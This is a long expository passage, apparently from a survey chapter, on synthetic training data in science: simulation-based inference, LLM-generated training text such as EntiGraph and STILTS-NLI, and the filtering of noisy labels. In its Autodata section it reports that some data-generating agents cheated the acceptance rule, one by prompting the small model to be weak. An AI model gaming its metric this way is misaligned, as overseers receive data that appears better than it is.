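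In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) found that every algorithm they tested, including approximate Bayesian computation, could produce overconfident posteriors. Combining several trained networks made the results more reliable. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that overconfidence does much more harm than underconfidence. A credible region that is too narrow can lead a scientist to reject the true value, while one that is too wide wastes some of the information in the data.

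A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would be useless but would still pass this test, because its 90 percent regions would contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The log loss on new simulations helps to detect such a network because it penalises needlessly vague answers. Neither measure can detect a faulty simulator, since both use data from that simulator.

### When the real process lies outside the prior

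Suppose a network has trained only on coins with a $\theta$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the real coin lands heads 95 times in 100 tosses. Even exact Bayesian inference would give a wrong answer with high confidence, putting 95 percent of the probability between 0.58 and 0.60, because the prior excludes the true value. More tosses would only concentrate the answer closer to 0.60.

A trained network has a further problem when it is given 95 heads in 100 tosses. Every coin in its prior has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing that result, so the network has almost certainly never trained on it, and the loss places no real constraint on its answer. According to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), standard sampling methods at least settle on the closest model the simulator allows, which a scientist can interpret, whereas a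 network trained on bad simulations predicts poorly on real data.

Simulated throws can fail to match real ones because of either the simulator or the prior. If the simulator allows only light winds, a gust can carry a real ball farther than any simulated one. If the prior allows only forward throws, no simulation can match a ball thrown backwards. Deistler and colleagues warn that the network may then return a spurious posterior with no sign that anything is wrong, rather than the nearest plausible angle or a very uncertain answer. They recommend comparing simulated and real data before training.

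This check can miss errors that leave the data looking normal. If a simulator slightly underestimates the wind, nearly every real throw still falls within the simulated range, but the inferred angles are systematically wrong. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) addresses such cases by training a separate model of the simulator's errors. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that even a moderate mismatch can make posteriors less accurate and their stated uncertainties less reliable.

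*Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) studied the problem using real radio signals. The simulator models how a signal changes between transmitter and receiver. It has four unknown parameters, and the researchers knew it did not fully match reality. They had 100 measurements, each a series of 801 values. One network condensed the measurements into a few summary numbers, and another inferred the parameters from those numbers.

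The researchers then refined the second network's answer with a form of approximate Bayesian computation, which runs the simulator again for the actual observation. Simulations with the refined parameters matched the measurements much better than those with the unrefined ones. They also outperformed an earlier method that penalises the network during training when real summaries fall outside the simulated range. The researchers suggest that the network that makes the summaries handles unfamiliar data better than the one that infers the parameters. The refined parameters may still be wrong despite the closer match, because the simulator has the same faults.

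The refinement is slower because each new observation needs more simulations. Other remedies have a similar drawback. Kelly and Frazier (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, concentrate training on simulations that resemble the observed data. This improved accuracy and stated uncertainties in two synthetic examples and one real one, but it makes the network specific to one observation.

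### Broader simulators and real data

A developer can also vary the simulator's settings so widely that real conditions are likely to fall within their range. In robotics, Tobin and colleagues trained object detectors only on simulated images with random textures and lighting. The detectors then located real objects to within centimetres, according to the summary in Vepsäläinen (2026), *SYNTHICS*. Because the detectors had learned to ignore texture and lighting, they handled a real scene like any other variation, and the training images did not need to look real.

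A broader prior protects against surprises but makes predictions from small datasets less accurate when the narrow prior was right. With all values of $\theta$ allowed, 95 heads in 100 tosses give a prediction of 0.94, much better than the narrow prior's 0.59. But if a fair coin lands heads in three of four tosses, the broad prior gives 0.67 and the narrow one 0.51. Deistler and colleagues add that a broad prior needs many more simulations, because much of the training is on cases unlike any real data.

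The kind of variety also matters. Vepsäläinen generated artificial datasets from random equations whose structure resembled that of 100 known physics equations. He used them to choose among 20 settings for a tree-based model, then checked how well each choice worked on real data. The physics-like datasets led on average to the sixth-best setting, as did tuning on the real data. Datasets from arbitrary random equations led to the tenth-best, and pure noise led to the nineteenth.

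Real examples can supply patterns that the designers of a prior have overlooked. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued training TabPFN-v2 on selected real tables, and the resulting model beat the original on most test datasets. However, real tables are limited in number, and developers must keep them separate from the test data. A few relevant examples can be enough when the target is a single system, as when Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned their general model on 25 structures to adapt it to water.

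## Scientific training text written by language models

To train specialist models, developers use general language models to write text that simulators cannot produce, such as explanations of theories, answers to questions about papers, and commands translated from astronomers' requests. Unlike a simulator's answers, this text is not correct by construction, and most of it has no verifier as strict as Lean.

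### From source documents to a trained student

In most projects, developers choose source documents, have a teacher model write questions, explanations or reasoning based on them, check the results, remove duplicates and train the student model on what is left. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied these steps to 1.8 million papers from arXiv, a public archive of research papers.

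They first removed reference lists, appendices and figures, then duplicates, malformed papers and any paper containing a complete question from their tests, since the model being trained could otherwise memorise the answer. A language model then reconstructed how someone might have written each paper. It added a request for the paper, a plan, and reasoning before each section, but left the sections themselves unchanged. This turned about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into nearly 60 billion. The language model already had each finished section when it wrote the reasoning, so the reasoning is plausible but invented.

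Xu and colleagues trained a general model with 7 billion parameters on 30 billion of these tokens. They mixed in 20 billion tokens of ordinary web text so that the model would forget less of what it already knew. Developers call this stage continued pretraining. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, with the loss

$$\ell(\theta)=-\sum_{j}\log p_\theta\big(Y_j\mid q,\,Y_{<j}\big)$$

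where $q$ is the request, $Y_j$ is token number $j$ of the text that follows it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to that token. This is the same log loss that trains TabPFN, applied to one token at a time. A shorter second stage, called instruction tuning, trains the model on pairs of requests and answers.

To measure the value of the generated text, Xu and colleagues trained another student on the same papers without the generated text. It averaged 52.1 on four scientific writing benchmarks, compared with 51.9 for instruction tuning alone. Students trained on the reconstructed papers scored 53.5 to 54.3, and the best of them learned from the smallest of three teachers, which had 4 billion parameters. The generated text made little difference on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, where these students scored between 37.6 and 40.4 percent, compared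 with 39.6 percent for instruction tuning alone.

Textbooks are another common format. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) describes a 2023 project in which a language model wrote textbooks and coding exercises. The developers varied the topic and intended reader because a model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to write similar texts. They later released strong models trained on synthetic text, but have not made the original data and prompts public.

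Legal terms also affect the choice of teacher model. As of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibited customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. Whether a narrow scientific tool competes with a general assistant is open to interpretation. Licences for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are often more permissive. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has let developers train other models on Llama's outputs, provided that the name of any such model they distribute begins with "Llama". Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restriction. Providers revise their terms, so developers need to check the version in force when they generate the data.

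### Rearranging a small set of documents

Specialist knowledge often exists in only a few documents, and a language model learns a fact poorly when it appears only once in the training data. According to Yang and colleagues, a model may need hundreds or thousands of different statements of the same fact. Their method, EntiGraph, generates these statements from those few documents.

A general model first lists the important entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. Then, with the document in its prompt, it writes a text about how the entities in each pair and triple are related. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so the same instructions produce 1,330 different prompts.

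Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books, mostly fiction and journalism, using 4,609 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 Turbo expanded the sources from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, or from about 5,000 to 1.7 million per source on average. Training on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy when answering from memory from 39.5 to 56.2 percent, where guessing would give 25. Each doubling of the generated text added roughly the same number of percentage points, so the last doubling took more than 200 million tokens to match the gain from much smaller ones earlier.

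Training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the student slightly worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow collection damaged its general command of English. They also tried paraphrasing the articles repeatedly with three fixed prompts. Accuracy rose much more slowly than with EntiGraph, and they stopped at 38 million tokens, when the gap was already clear. Rewording an article leaves the same facts next to each other, whereas EntiGraph brings together facts from different parts of the text.

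Suppose a textbook states on one page that a drug blocks an enzyme, and on another that the enzyme breaks down a hormone. The book never mentions the drug and the hormone together, but a text about that pair has to state the connection. Yang and colleagues turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. Entities are points, the source states each possible link between two of them with probability $p$, and a student knows only the links that appear in its training text. Each generated text picks two entities at random and, if a chain of stated links leads from the first to the second, adds the direct link and those to the points along the way. After $t$ texts, the share of links that the student knows is approximately

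$$A_t\approx p+C\Big(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

Here $C$ is the share of pairs that some chain connects, $a_k$ is the chance that one generated text supplies a link of type $k$, and $\mu(k)$ is the share of links of that type. The curve rises steeply at first, then by equal amounts with each doubling, and finally levels off at $p+C$. It closely fits the measured accuracy.

With 1,000 entities and an average of two stated links from each, the source contains 0.2 percent of the possible links. In this model, training on the generated text raises the share the student knows to about 64 percent. Generating more text never adds the remaining 36 percent, because no chain of stated links connects those entities. EntiGraph therefore makes implied facts explicit but adds no facts that the source leaves undetermined, as long as the teacher sticks to the source.

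GPT-4 Turbo knows far more than Llama 3 8B, so some of the gain could have come from the teacher's knowledge. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that extends the work, repeats the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the teacher, which is about as strong as the student. The accuracy curve was lower but had the same slope, and after 334 million tokens the student still beat the score GPT-4 Turbo got from memory. The larger teacher's knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, though a better teacher clearly helps.

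The researchers also checked 150 sentences of the GPT-4 text by hand. They judged 53 percent to be subjective, such as interpretations of a character, and found support in the source for 94 percent of the rest. Yang warns that the error rate may be higher for a difficult research paper than for these fairly simple articles. In a test closer to scientific use, on transcripts of 15 lectures in technical subjects such as data science, EntiGraph raised accuracy from 48.3 to 53.9 percent. This was about a third of the gain on the articles, but the test used far less source text and only 32 million generated tokens.

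Another experiment in the dissertation used no outside teacher. Yang and his co-workers found pairs of related documents in a general training collection, trained a model to write the second document in each pair from the first, and used it to generate more text. In the best case, training on the added text closed 60 percent of the performance gap between repeating the same documents and training on 20 times as many distinct documents. Relations between documents can provide training signal that ordinary training misses.

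Later methods build on EntiGraph or combine with it. *SPA* (2026) also expands a small collection before training, without using the test questions. *KItCAT* (2026) changes the training by corrupting part of the input. Models trained this way answered more questions correctly on average than models given ordinary next-token training, and the method also helped when the training text was produced by EntiGraph or by paraphrasing.

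### An assistant for astronomy commands

Commands are easier to check than explanations because a program can at least test their syntax. In *STILTS-NLI*, Shaw, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters to turn task descriptions in ordinary English into commands for STILTS, a program that astronomers use to filter, combine and plot large tables.

The STILTS manual supplied only about 150 examples, so the researchers limited the project to 12 of the program's 49 tasks and looked for a language model to write more examples. Models available before August 2025 often invented STILTS functions. Newer models, when asked for more than 20 examples at a time, wrote a script that cycled through the options, which covered the commands well but produced few natural-sounding requests. The researchers chose the output of NotebookLM, a Google service that could take in the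 whole manual, because it had the most natural requests and the most accurate commands.

Of 7,270 generated pairs, 3,056 failed the checks. The researchers repaired 2,014 of these, many of which only lacked quotation marks, and discarded 1,042. The remaining 6,228 pairs had acceptable syntax, with an exception for plotting commands that failed only because a file was missing. The researchers checked only by eye whether each command matched the request, which matters because a command can run without errors and still select the wrong stars.

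The student model made one pass through the manual in about two minutes, then trained on the pairs for about 30 minutes on one graphics card. A 27-billion-parameter version took 12 hours on four more powerful processors and did no better. On held-out pairs, the average similarity between generated and expected commands was 0.91 for the small model and 0.89 for the large one, where 1 means identical. The score compares the commands' text, not their effects, and the held-out pairs came from the same teacher as the training pairs.

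Shaw and colleagues also wrote four new requests and gave them to general models in September and October 2025. STILTS-NLI completed all four, Gemini 2.5 Pro three, and the free version of GPT-5 two. The general models failed by inventing functions or using invalid options. Four requests are too few to rank the models. The printed prompts also contain no part of the manual, which the researchers had given to general models when using them as teachers. The fairest comparison would be with a general model that has the manual in its prompt and can run the syntax checker.

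### Worked reasoning and knowledge graphs

Questions in medicine or chemistry often take several steps to answer. A teacher model can write out those steps, and a student model trained on them learns to produce the reasoning as well as the answer. In an experiment in Yang's dissertation, Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning for 1,000 difficult questions. Training Qwen2.5-32B, a general model with 32 billion parameters, on the questions and reasoning took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The table compares the resulting student, s1-32B, with Qwen2.5-32B and two other reasoning models. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

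| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0 | 59.6 |
| R1 distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Not public | 44.6 | 73.3 |

About half of the answers in the 1,000 examples were wrong, yet the student improved on both tests. Yang concludes that the student already had the underlying ability and learned a pattern of reasoning from the examples. The table fits this view. The model trained on 800 times as many examples did much better than s1-32B in mathematics but only 2.5 points better in science, where the answer often depends on knowing particular facts. However, the two models had different teachers, so the differences in their scores may not be due to the number of examples alone.

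A knowledge graph can supply the facts and the order of the reasoning steps for a training question. It stores facts as links between named things, for instance that the antibiotic clarithromycin inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4, that CYP3A4 breaks down the cholesterol drug simvastatin, and that too much simvastatin can damage muscle. A program picks a chain of links, and a language model turns it into a question about a patient on simvastatin who develops muscle pain after taking clarithromycin. The chain provides the answer and an outline of the reasoning. Training can start with questions built from single links and move on to longer chains.

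In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that small models trained this way could master "complex domain-specific reasoning". They point out that a model trained only on good domain text learns the vocabulary and facts but often fails to combine them. They also expect graph-based examples to avoid model collapse, because the facts come from outside the language model. More broadly, they propose a group of specialist models, with a small general model that splits each question into parts and sends each part to the right specialist.

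The argument is strongest in fields with a complete and reliable set of rules, as in AlphaGeometry, which Belova and colleagues cite. Medical graphs are less complete. The chain above omits the dose, the patient's age and other drugs, any of which could change the right answer. The language model that writes the question may also add a detail that makes the answer wrong even though every link in the chain is true. Formal proofs of mistranslated problems have the same weakness, and a knowledge graph also has no equivalent of the Lean kernel to check the finished reasoning.

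### An agent that revises its questions

In the projects above, people designed the prompts and decided how to improve them. Facebook Research's *Autodata*, published in April 2026, gives much of this work to an agent, a language model that plans steps and runs other programs. In the main experiment, the agent wrote questions about computer science papers to train Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

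For each paper, one model writes a question, a reference answer and a list of marking criteria. Another checks that the question does not give away the answer. The small model then answers three times, and if its scores are low enough, a much larger model with 397 billion parameters also answers three times. A judge model marks the answers. The agent accepts a question only if

$$\bar w\le 65,\qquad 60\le \bar s<95,\qquad \bar s-\bar w\ge 20$$

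where $\bar w$ and $\bar s$ are the average percentage scores of the small and large models. The first condition removes easy questions. The second removes those that are trivial or too hard even for the large model, and the third requires a clear difference between the two. If a question fails, the agent reports the reason and asks for a new one from a different angle. It typically took three to five rounds, so a question accepted in the fifth could have needed as many as 30 attempted answers. More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,117 questions.

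When a model wrote questions in a single attempt, the small and large models scored almost the same, at 71.4 and 73.3 percent. On the agent's questions they scored 43.7 and 77.8 percent, so the gap grew from 1.9 to 34 points. Much of this increase follows from the acceptance rule, which discards every question with a gap below 20 points. To test whether the agent's questions are also better for training, which matters more, Facebook Research trained the small model on each kind of question by reinforcement learning, using another model's marks as the reward. It reports a clear advantage for the agent's questions. But it tested the model on 100 held-out questions of each kind, written by the same systems as the training questions, so the result does not show that the small model became better at computer science in general.

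A second program then revised the agent's instructions and code. It tried 233 changes and kept 126, which raised the share of questions that met the acceptance rule from 12.8 to 42.4 percent. The program used the same 25 validation papers to decide which changes to keep, so the final figure is probably somewhat too high, even though the researchers averaged it over several evaluations.

The acceptance rule measures how well a question separates two models, and some agents cheated to satisfy it. In one case, an agent changed the small model's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widened the gap between the models without improving the question. Other questions depended too heavily on particular numbers from a paper's experiments, and a question about an obscure number can also separate the models. Facebook Research has partly addressed the cheating and recommends keeping people involved in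 creating the data.

### Do specialists match general models?

The source of a test makes a large difference to the answer. Xu and colleagues built a writing test, PAW-Bench, from papers published after those in their training data. GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks and marking criteria, but the method was much the same as for one of their training sets. When they replaced 10,000 of a student's instruction-tuning examples with examples from that set, the results on three tests moved in different directions:

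| Test | Original examples only | With 10,000 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| PAW-Bench (their own) | 55.4 | 63.7 |
| WritingBench (independent) | 49.3 | 47.3 |
| LongBench-Write (independent) | 60.8 | 56.5 |

The gain in the first row and the declines in the other two suggest that the new examples mainly made the student better at this kind of task, rather than at writing in general. The loss of the replaced examples may explain part of the declines. GPT-5.5 also graded the writing. Two other judge models agreed that the group's students were better overall than the comparison models, but no people have evaluated the writing yet.

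In independent tests, specialists outperform general models on some tasks and trail them on others. The EntiGraph student scored 56.2 percent from memory, compared with 51.3 percent for the far larger GPT-4. With the relevant article in its prompt, however, GPT-4 scored 86.1 percent. The EntiGraph student reached only 62.6 percent when a search system supplied passages from the articles, although the search found the right article for almost every question. Llama 3 8B without the EntiGraph training scored 60.4 percent with the same kind of search, which was higher than the trained student's score from memory. Generated training text therefore added only about two percentage points when the model could search the articles. On GPQA Diamond, s1-32B scored almost 14 points below o1-preview, although it scored higher in mathematics.

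The general models in these comparisons all date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparisons don't show that a specialist matches the general models of 2026. The case for a specialist is strongest for a narrow task with rigid syntax that rarely appears in general training data, such as writing STILTS commands. Even for STILTS, the evidence comes from only four requests to models that their developers have since replaced.

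The cost comparison depends on how often people use the specialist. A general model needs no preparation, while a specialist has to recover the cost of generating data, checking them and training. If preparation costs $F$, and each query costs $c_g$ with the general model and $c_s$ with the specialist, the specialist becomes cheaper after

$$N=\frac{F}{c_g-c_s}$$

queries. Suppose preparation costs $5,000, mostly in experts' time, and a query costs one cent with the general model and a tenth of a cent with the specialist. The specialist then pays for itself after about 556,000 queries. A large observatory might reach that number, but a single research group probably would not.

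The EntiGraph experiment gives a similar result without assumed prices. A general model would read about 23 million tokens to answer all 4,609 questions with the relevant article in the prompt. The teacher wrote 455 million tokens to prepare the student, which is as much as a general model would read to answer 91,000 questions. Writing a token usually costs more than reading one, so the break-even point is probably higher. Each new document also requires more generation and training, whereas a search system only has to index it.

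Belova and colleagues expect specialists to use orders of magnitude less energy per query, because a question would activate only the small models it needs. STILTS-NLI's memory requirements support the general idea, since the trained model runs on an ordinary laptop in about 5 gigabytes, or 12 with a second small model that handles the conversation. Shaw and colleagues chose a small open model mainly so that astronomers could run it without paying a provider or having its behaviour change with the provider's updates. They consider data the main obstacle to covering the other 37 tasks, because generating more pairs is fairly easy but checking them takes a lot of expert time.

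## How wrong labels reach the student and what filtering removes

The STILTS project found that checking generated examples takes expert time, so it helps to know which errors do the most harm. A student model can average out many random errors, but it learns to reproduce systematic ones.

### Random and systematic errors

A teacher's label for an input $x$ has three parts:

$$g(x)=y(x)+b(x)+\varepsilon$$

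Each label is the sum of the true answer $y(x)$, an error $b(x)$ that recurs for the same kind of input, and an error $\varepsilon$ that varies unpredictably and averages zero. If training minimises the squared difference, the best prediction for $x$ is the average label, $y(x)+b(x)$, which still contains the systematic error. For example, if the labels for 100 similar structures have independent random errors of 30 meV/Å, the error of their average is about 3 meV/Å. If all 100 labels are 30 meV/Å too high, their average is also 30 meV/Å too high.

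Coarse-grained simulations, which replace groups of atoms with single beads to save computing time, produce random errors of this kind. One arrangement of beads can correspond to many arrangements of the atoms, each with different forces. The force in each snapshot is therefore a noisy sample of the average force that the bead model needs. In *Knowledge Distillation of Noisy Force Labels for Improved Coarse-Grained Force Fields*, Olowookere, Matin and colleagues (2025) trained eight teachers on such forces from 1,000 snapshots of a liquid made of choline chloride and urea. Training students on the teachers' averaged forces and bead energies improved the simulated structure and the stability of the simulations.

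Averaging has limits, which Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026) measured in *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*. They calculated the forces between argon atoms from a simple formula, added random errors to the training labels and tested the trained models against the exact values. Noise of up to 0.1 meV/Å made little difference. The models' errors rose once the noise exceeded their error on clean data, but least for MACE, the most complex of the three kinds of model.

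Some methods trade one kind of error for the other. Quantum Monte Carlo calculates energies and forces by random sampling, so its labels are noisy. However, Ceperley, Jensen and colleagues argue in *Training models using forces computed by stochastic electronic structure methods* (2023) that its systematic errors are smaller. The noise can make a model trained on these labels less accurate. In *High pressure hydrogen by machine learning and quantum Monte Carlo* (2021), a model of the difference between two DFT variants predicted forces up to twice as accurately as a model of the difference between quantum Monte Carlo and DFT.

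A student can inherit its teacher's systematic errors. In *Distilling Large-Scale Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to Predict Long-Timescale Electrolyte Transport Properties*, Amin, Jian and colleagues (2026) distilled a small version of UMA into a separate student for each of 16 battery electrolytes. The students' densities differed from the teacher's by only 1.1 percent on average, but both overestimated the measured densities by about 10 percent on average. Molecules in a liquid that is too dense have less room to move. The students' viscosities were on average 2.1 times the measured values, and the ions and solvent molecules diffused about half as fast as in experiments. Amin and colleagues attribute both errors mainly to the inherited density.

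A systematic error can be easy to fix once someone has found it. Three general force fields, including MACE-MP-0, predicted forces that were too weak at surfaces, around defects and in other high-energy arrangements, because most of their training structures were close to equilibrium. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a single additional data point was enough to correct the error.

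### Student, teacher and ground truth

A student's error is the sum of its difference from the teacher and the teacher's difference from the truth. Let $\delta$ be the typical size of the student's disagreement with the teacher, $\lambda$ the typical size of the teacher's error, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. The student's typical error is then

$$e=\sqrt{\delta^2+\lambda^2+2\rho\,\delta\lambda}$$

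If the two are uncorrelated, the last term disappears and $e=\sqrt{\delta^2+\lambda^2}$. Gardner and colleagues compared their water students with this simpler formula. Their teacher's error was 32 meV/Å, so a student that disagreed with the teacher by 20 meV/Å should have an error of $\sqrt{400+1024}$, or about 38. Halving the disagreement to 10 would reduce the student's error only to 34, while halving the teacher's error to 16 would reduce it to 26. The formula is exact for root-mean-square errors, but Gardner and colleagues applied it to mean absolute errors, which also requires assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

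Their students came closer to DFT than the formula predicts. Where the teacher's force was too high, the student's tended to be lower than the teacher's, which makes $\rho$ negative. In the example above, a correlation of −0.2 would reduce the expected error from 38 to 34, and a correlation below about −0.31 would make the student more accurate than its teacher. A small student may smooth out some of the teacher's irregular errors, but Gardner and colleagues do not settle on a cause and call for a more systematic study.

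Zhou and colleagues trained identical students on teacher labels and on DFT labels, so their results allow a rough check of the formula on other materials. If we assume that a student fits its teacher about as closely as an identical student fits DFT, we can use the formula to predict the error of the student trained on teacher labels. The table gives root-mean-square force errors against DFT, in meV/Å.

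| Material | Teacher | Student with DFT labels | Student with teacher labels, predicted | Student with teacher labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron arsenide and gallium nitride | 26 | 39 | 47 | 44 |
| Copper and carbon | 52 | 135 | 144 | 140 |
| Silicon carbide and carbon | 116 | 501 | 514 | 502 |

The measured errors are again lower than predicted, though the differences are small and the assumption is untested. For silicon carbide, the student's own error is so large that the teacher's adds almost nothing. *Graph atomic cluster expansion for foundational machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) found a similarly small gap for metal alloys, with force errors of 158 meV/Å after training on teacher labels and 149 meV/Å after training on DFT labels.

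### The arithmetic of filtering

Some generated labels are simply right or wrong, and a check can remove many of the wrong ones. Suppose the generator is right with probability $a$, and the check passes a fraction $r$ of right answers and $w$ of wrong ones. The share of accepted labels that are correct is

$$P=\frac{ar}{ar+(1-a)w}$$

Take a check that passes 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, and a generator that is right on 80 percent of easy cases and 10 percent of hard ones. With 1,000 cases of each kind, the result is:

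| Cases | Right before filtering | Right and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Hard | 100 | 95 | 180 | 35% |

Hard cases were half of the candidates but are only about a quarter of the accepted data, and they contain 180 of the 220 wrong labels. The accepted data are 80 percent correct overall, but the hard cases are much less accurate than the easy ones. To make the hard cases 95 percent correct, as the easy ones are, the check could pass no more than about 0.6 percent of wrong answers. A formal proof checker can meet that standard, but most scientific checks cannot.

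If a second check had the same pass rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would raise the correct share of the hard cases to 71 percent, although only 126 of the 1,000 cases would survive. If it made exactly the same mistakes, the share would stay at 35 percent. The same reasoning applies to the generator and its check, so a filter's independence from the generator matters as much as its average accuracy.

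### How independent is the check?

The filters below are ordered from least to most independent of the generator. Later filters mostly take more resources to run, though testing physical constraints usually takes few.

| Filter | What it relies on | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's own confidence | The same trained model | Confident mistakes |
| Agreement among models | Models that often share training data | Mistakes the models have in common |
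| Physical constraints | A known law | Errors that obey the law |
| Reference calculation | A separate theoretical method | Faults in the method or its settings |
| Experiment | Measurement | Measurement errors |

Confidence filters can discard a large share of the data. *Fitness aligned structural modeling enables scalable virtual screening with AuroBind* (2025), which describes a model for finding drug candidates, predicted structures for about 500,000 complexes of a protein and a small molecule and kept about 230,000, mainly on the basis of three confidence scores. *FLOWR.root* (2025) filtered on confidence, molecular geometry and estimated binding strength, which cut about 5 million complexes to 1.5 million. It cites earlier evidence that high-confidence structures improve predictions of binding strength, while less confident ones add little or do harm.

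Another option is to sample many structures from one model and see whether they agree. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) tested this with seven models and found that agreement does indicate accuracy. But a mistake the model learned in training can recur in every sample. In one of the paper's examples, all 25 structures from AlphaFold 3 are wrong.

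Agreement between separate models is also weak evidence that a label is correct if the models learned from the same examples. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of one general model on the same ten structures of crystalline aluminium oxide. They accepted a label only if the four copies predicted nearly the same forces, and counted it as bad if its force error exceeded 50 meV/Å. At the strictest agreement threshold, fewer than 1 percent of the accepted labels for crystals were bad, compared with 28 percent for liquid and glassy structures. Across the thresholds tested, students trained on the accepted liquid and glassy labels had a 99th-percentile force error 8 to 15 percent higher than students trained on DFT labels for the same structures.

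Dong and colleagues got better results by measuring how familiar each structure was to the teacher. At first, a structure passed only if it was at least as familiar as the least familiar of the teacher's ten training structures. Five of the 423 liquid and glassy structures passed, and one of those had a bad label. After ten more DFT calculations had improved the teacher, many more passed, and about 6 percent of the accepted labels were bad. Students trained on these labels matched those trained on DFT labels to within about 1 percent.

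More varied models help, but they still miss many errors. Zhou and colleagues used four general models from different families to guide their label corrections. The tenth of structures on which these models disagreed most included 42 to 56 percent of the worst tenth of the teacher's labels, whereas a random tenth would include 10 percent. On the development data, expanding the group from four models to 22 reduced the share of the worst labels it identified from 62 to 36 percent, probably because the added models were less accurate.

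Physical laws provide a check that does not depend on a trained model. For example, the forces on all the atoms in a molecule must add up to zero when nothing outside the molecule acts on it. Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025) used this rule to test DFT datasets in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*. In one part of ANI-1x, a widely used collection, only 0.1 percent of structures met their threshold. When they recalculated 1,000 of these structures with stricter settings, the typical force component changed by 33 meV/Å, about the same as the error of the fine-tuned water teacher.

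But errors on different atoms can cancel, so a structure can pass this test and still have wrong forces. A force field that derives its forces from an energy always passes, no matter how inaccurate it is, because moving the whole molecule does not change the energy.

Reference calculations can show where a teacher departs from DFT, but not where DFT itself is wrong. Kuryla and colleagues found that large force errors in SPICE, another DFT dataset, often occurred in structures containing bromine or iodine. A student could learn such errors as if they were properties of those elements.

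Only an experiment can reveal an error that the teacher shares with its reference method. In the electrolyte study, the students agreed almost perfectly with their teacher on density, and the problem appeared only when their predictions were compared with measured densities. But a density measurement does not show which force labels need correcting.

### Judges that share the generator's errors

Developers often check generated scientific text with a second language model. If the second model makes the same mistake as the generator, it accepts the wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade one another and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider or family. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

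Filtering works much less well when the judge and the generator share errors. Suppose a judge accepts 20 percent of wrong answers in general but 60 percent of this generator's wrong answers. The share of accepted answers on hard cases that are correct then falls from 35 to 15 percent.

A panel of judges is worth less than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

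$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21}\approx 3.5$$

Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be less informative than five independent ones. In up to 28 percent of comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

Changing the kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models from two other companies. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Shared training may be the cause, but human graders may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of these errors are differences of convention.

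### Whether filtering improves the student

Filtering often helps. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset worked much better than training on unfiltered synthetic data, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written dataset. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows mathematically, for linear regression, that the gain from filtering depends on the amount of data, the verifier's bias and how strictly it selects.

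Filtering out wrong answers can bring only a modest gain when the examples are worked solutions. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter student learned mathematics from a smaller teacher's solutions. It scored 50.0 percent when trained with all the solutions, 53.5 percent with only those that reached the right answer, and 50.3 percent with only those that reached a wrong one. Unlike a wrong force label, a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps for the student to learn from.

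In *Hint Tuning* (2026), filtering lowered the student's scores. Training on 1,000 worked solutions gave 50.0 percent on the 2025 AIME, while training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3 percent. On another mathematics competition, the score fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. The filter had mostly removed long solutions to difficult problems, much as the check in the arithmetic above removes hard cases. The smaller training set may also explain part of the loss, and the AIME difference is only two problems out of 30.

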